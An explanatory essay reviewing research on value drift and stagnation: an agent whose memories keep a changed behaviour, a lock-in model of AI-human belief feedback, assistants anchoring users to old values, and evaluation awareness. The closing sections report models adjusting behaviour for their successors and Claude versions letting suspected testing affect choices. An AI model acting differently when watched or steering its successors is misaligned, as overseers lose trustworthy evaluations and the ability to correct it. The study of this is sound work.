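An agent that keeps memories between tasks can carry a change forward. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether such an agent returns to normal when someone reverses the visible change. Before every task, the agent read a written description of itself, initially with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one with instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then worked with users who said they hated long analysis, and it could store what it learned about them. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

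A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult work problems, such as what to do about a suspicious payment, from 1 to 7 for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 before the change, 7.0 with the new description and 5.4 after Tallam restored the old one, which described the agent as careful. The agent therefore kept 68% of its increase in decisiveness.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary because it used five tasks and one family of models. It also had no control agent that kept the careful description throughout while storing memories of the same impatient users. If such an agent had also scored 5.4, the temporary change of description would have made no difference.

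Even if the temporary change did matter, the agent may have been responding to a reason. An employee who learns that her team wants short answers will keep giving them after the company reprints its old handbook. She hasn't drifted, though it would be a mistake for her to treat a suspicious payment casually because her colleagues dislike long emails. To tell which the agent was doing, we would need to know whether it would still act decisively for a new team that had asked for caution.

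The experiment does give a reason not to judge an agent's stability by what it says about itself. The doctor who took the elixir could likewise have kept a "free clinic for the poor" sign on her door long after she stopped treating poor patients.

### How people and an AI can stop learning together

Stagnation is harder to observe in a single agent, because an agent that seems stuck may only need more time or a better teacher. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a group instead. In its model, one AI and many people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the age of a cave painting. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with a small random error. The AI combines everyone's estimates into one and announces it, and each person then combines that estimate with their own measurements.

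People in the model treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count some of their evidence twice. The AI learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them, and the cycle continues.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on how much they trust one another. Let *N* be the number of agents, including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. When the people's evidence goes to the AI and comes back, its weight has been multiplied by

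(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 101 agents and both trust levels at 0.1, this is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 1.

Suppose both trust levels are 0.09, so the product is 0.81. A piece of evidence returns with 0.81 of its original weight, then 0.66, then 0.53, and so on. People count it about 5.3 times in total, since 1/(1 − 0.81) is about 5.3. They become too confident, but new measurements keep correcting them and the group approaches the truth. If both trust levels are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the evidence returns with more weight each time. The earliest measurements have had the most time to gain weight, so their errors eventually outweigh everything people learn later.

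Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs approach the truth if the product is 1 or less. If it is greater than 1, the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right answer. In all 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

A false value may still be close to the truth, especially if many people measured carefully at the start. The model also assumes that nobody realises where the AI got its opinion. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking could help people escape, and that people tend to trust others less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically exceed the threshold.

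Everyone in this model keeps gathering evidence forever, but above the threshold they become so confident that it no longer makes any difference. Good's theorem doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that an agent gives evidence its proper weight, and they count the same evidence repeatedly. So a duty to keep inquiring would not be enough to prevent stagnation, and people would also have to ask where the opinions they rely on came from.

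### Evidence from simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues simulated this with opinions in ordinary language by having 100 copies of a language model play members of the public. Each held an opinion on a controversial subject, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from the group. The group converged near one extreme or the other on all four subjects tested. But language models playing people may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

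The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. If people and models were reinforcing each other's views, variety should fall, and it should start to fall faster when a newer model, trained on newer human data, replaced an older one.

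On the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three model changes they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences between their conversations, the estimated effect of new versions on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

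Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why variety fell when new versions came out. Users may have started bringing different tasks to the newer models. Variety can also fall because people learn, as it would if everyone who doubted that smoking causes cancer came to accept it. To show that users had become stuck, researchers would have to find false beliefs that people kept after seeing good evidence against them.

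### An assistant that remembers who you were

People might also fail to change their values when their circumstances change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from the user's past behaviour and pulls the user back towards those values. Meanwhile, the values that would serve people best in their society keep changing.

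Suppose these best values move at a steady speed *v*. Let *w* be how quickly the user learns from society, *λ* how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user, and *α* how strongly it influences the user. The user's values then end up behind by

*v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

If *w* is 0.05 and the assistant has no influence, the lag is 20*v*. If *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, it is 40*v*. Raising *α* alone to 0.5 increases the lag to 120*v*, but raising *λ* to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40*v*. An influential assistant therefore does less harm if it quickly notices when its user has changed.

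The simulations also include sudden changes in society. After a large change, people whose assistant had little influence on them soon adapted. Those whose assistant had a strong influence remained poorly adapted, and they kept using it because it still agreed with them.

The model's assumptions almost guarantee that a backward pull slows people down, but the calculation also shows how the lag depends on how fast the assistant learns. Whether the lag is bad depends on how society is changing. The model assumes that people do best by adopting the values that suit current conditions, but if a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that preserved its user's old values might do some good. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. So the model can show that people are falling behind their society, but not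 that their values have stopped improving.

### Reasoning about future change

According to the LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior because of how it will affect their successors, which in some cases they describe as future versions of themselves. Omohundro's argument suggests we should expect this from an agent that wants to keep its goals, but a model could also do it occasionally without any such lasting aim.

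Developers also have to decide how stable a model's values should be. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its AI model Claude, which explains how the company wants Claude to act and why. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Anthropic describes the constitution as "likely to change in important ways in the future." In a passage quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company also asks for a kind of stability, namely that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

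These two passages are compatible, because a person can act consistently on principles she expects to revise. But when Anthropic revises the constitution and trains Claude on the new version, Claude has not necessarily developed in the fullest sense. The hypnotist gave the cruel neighbour better opinions without helping him see why they were better. Training does more than this only if the model comes to understand the reasons for the change, which new behaviour alone doesn't show.

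Checking whether Claude behaves consistently is also difficult. For 43% of the transcripts in one of Anthropic's automated audits, an AI judge found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent version of Claude, that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its behaviour may be stable during an experiment even if its values are not.
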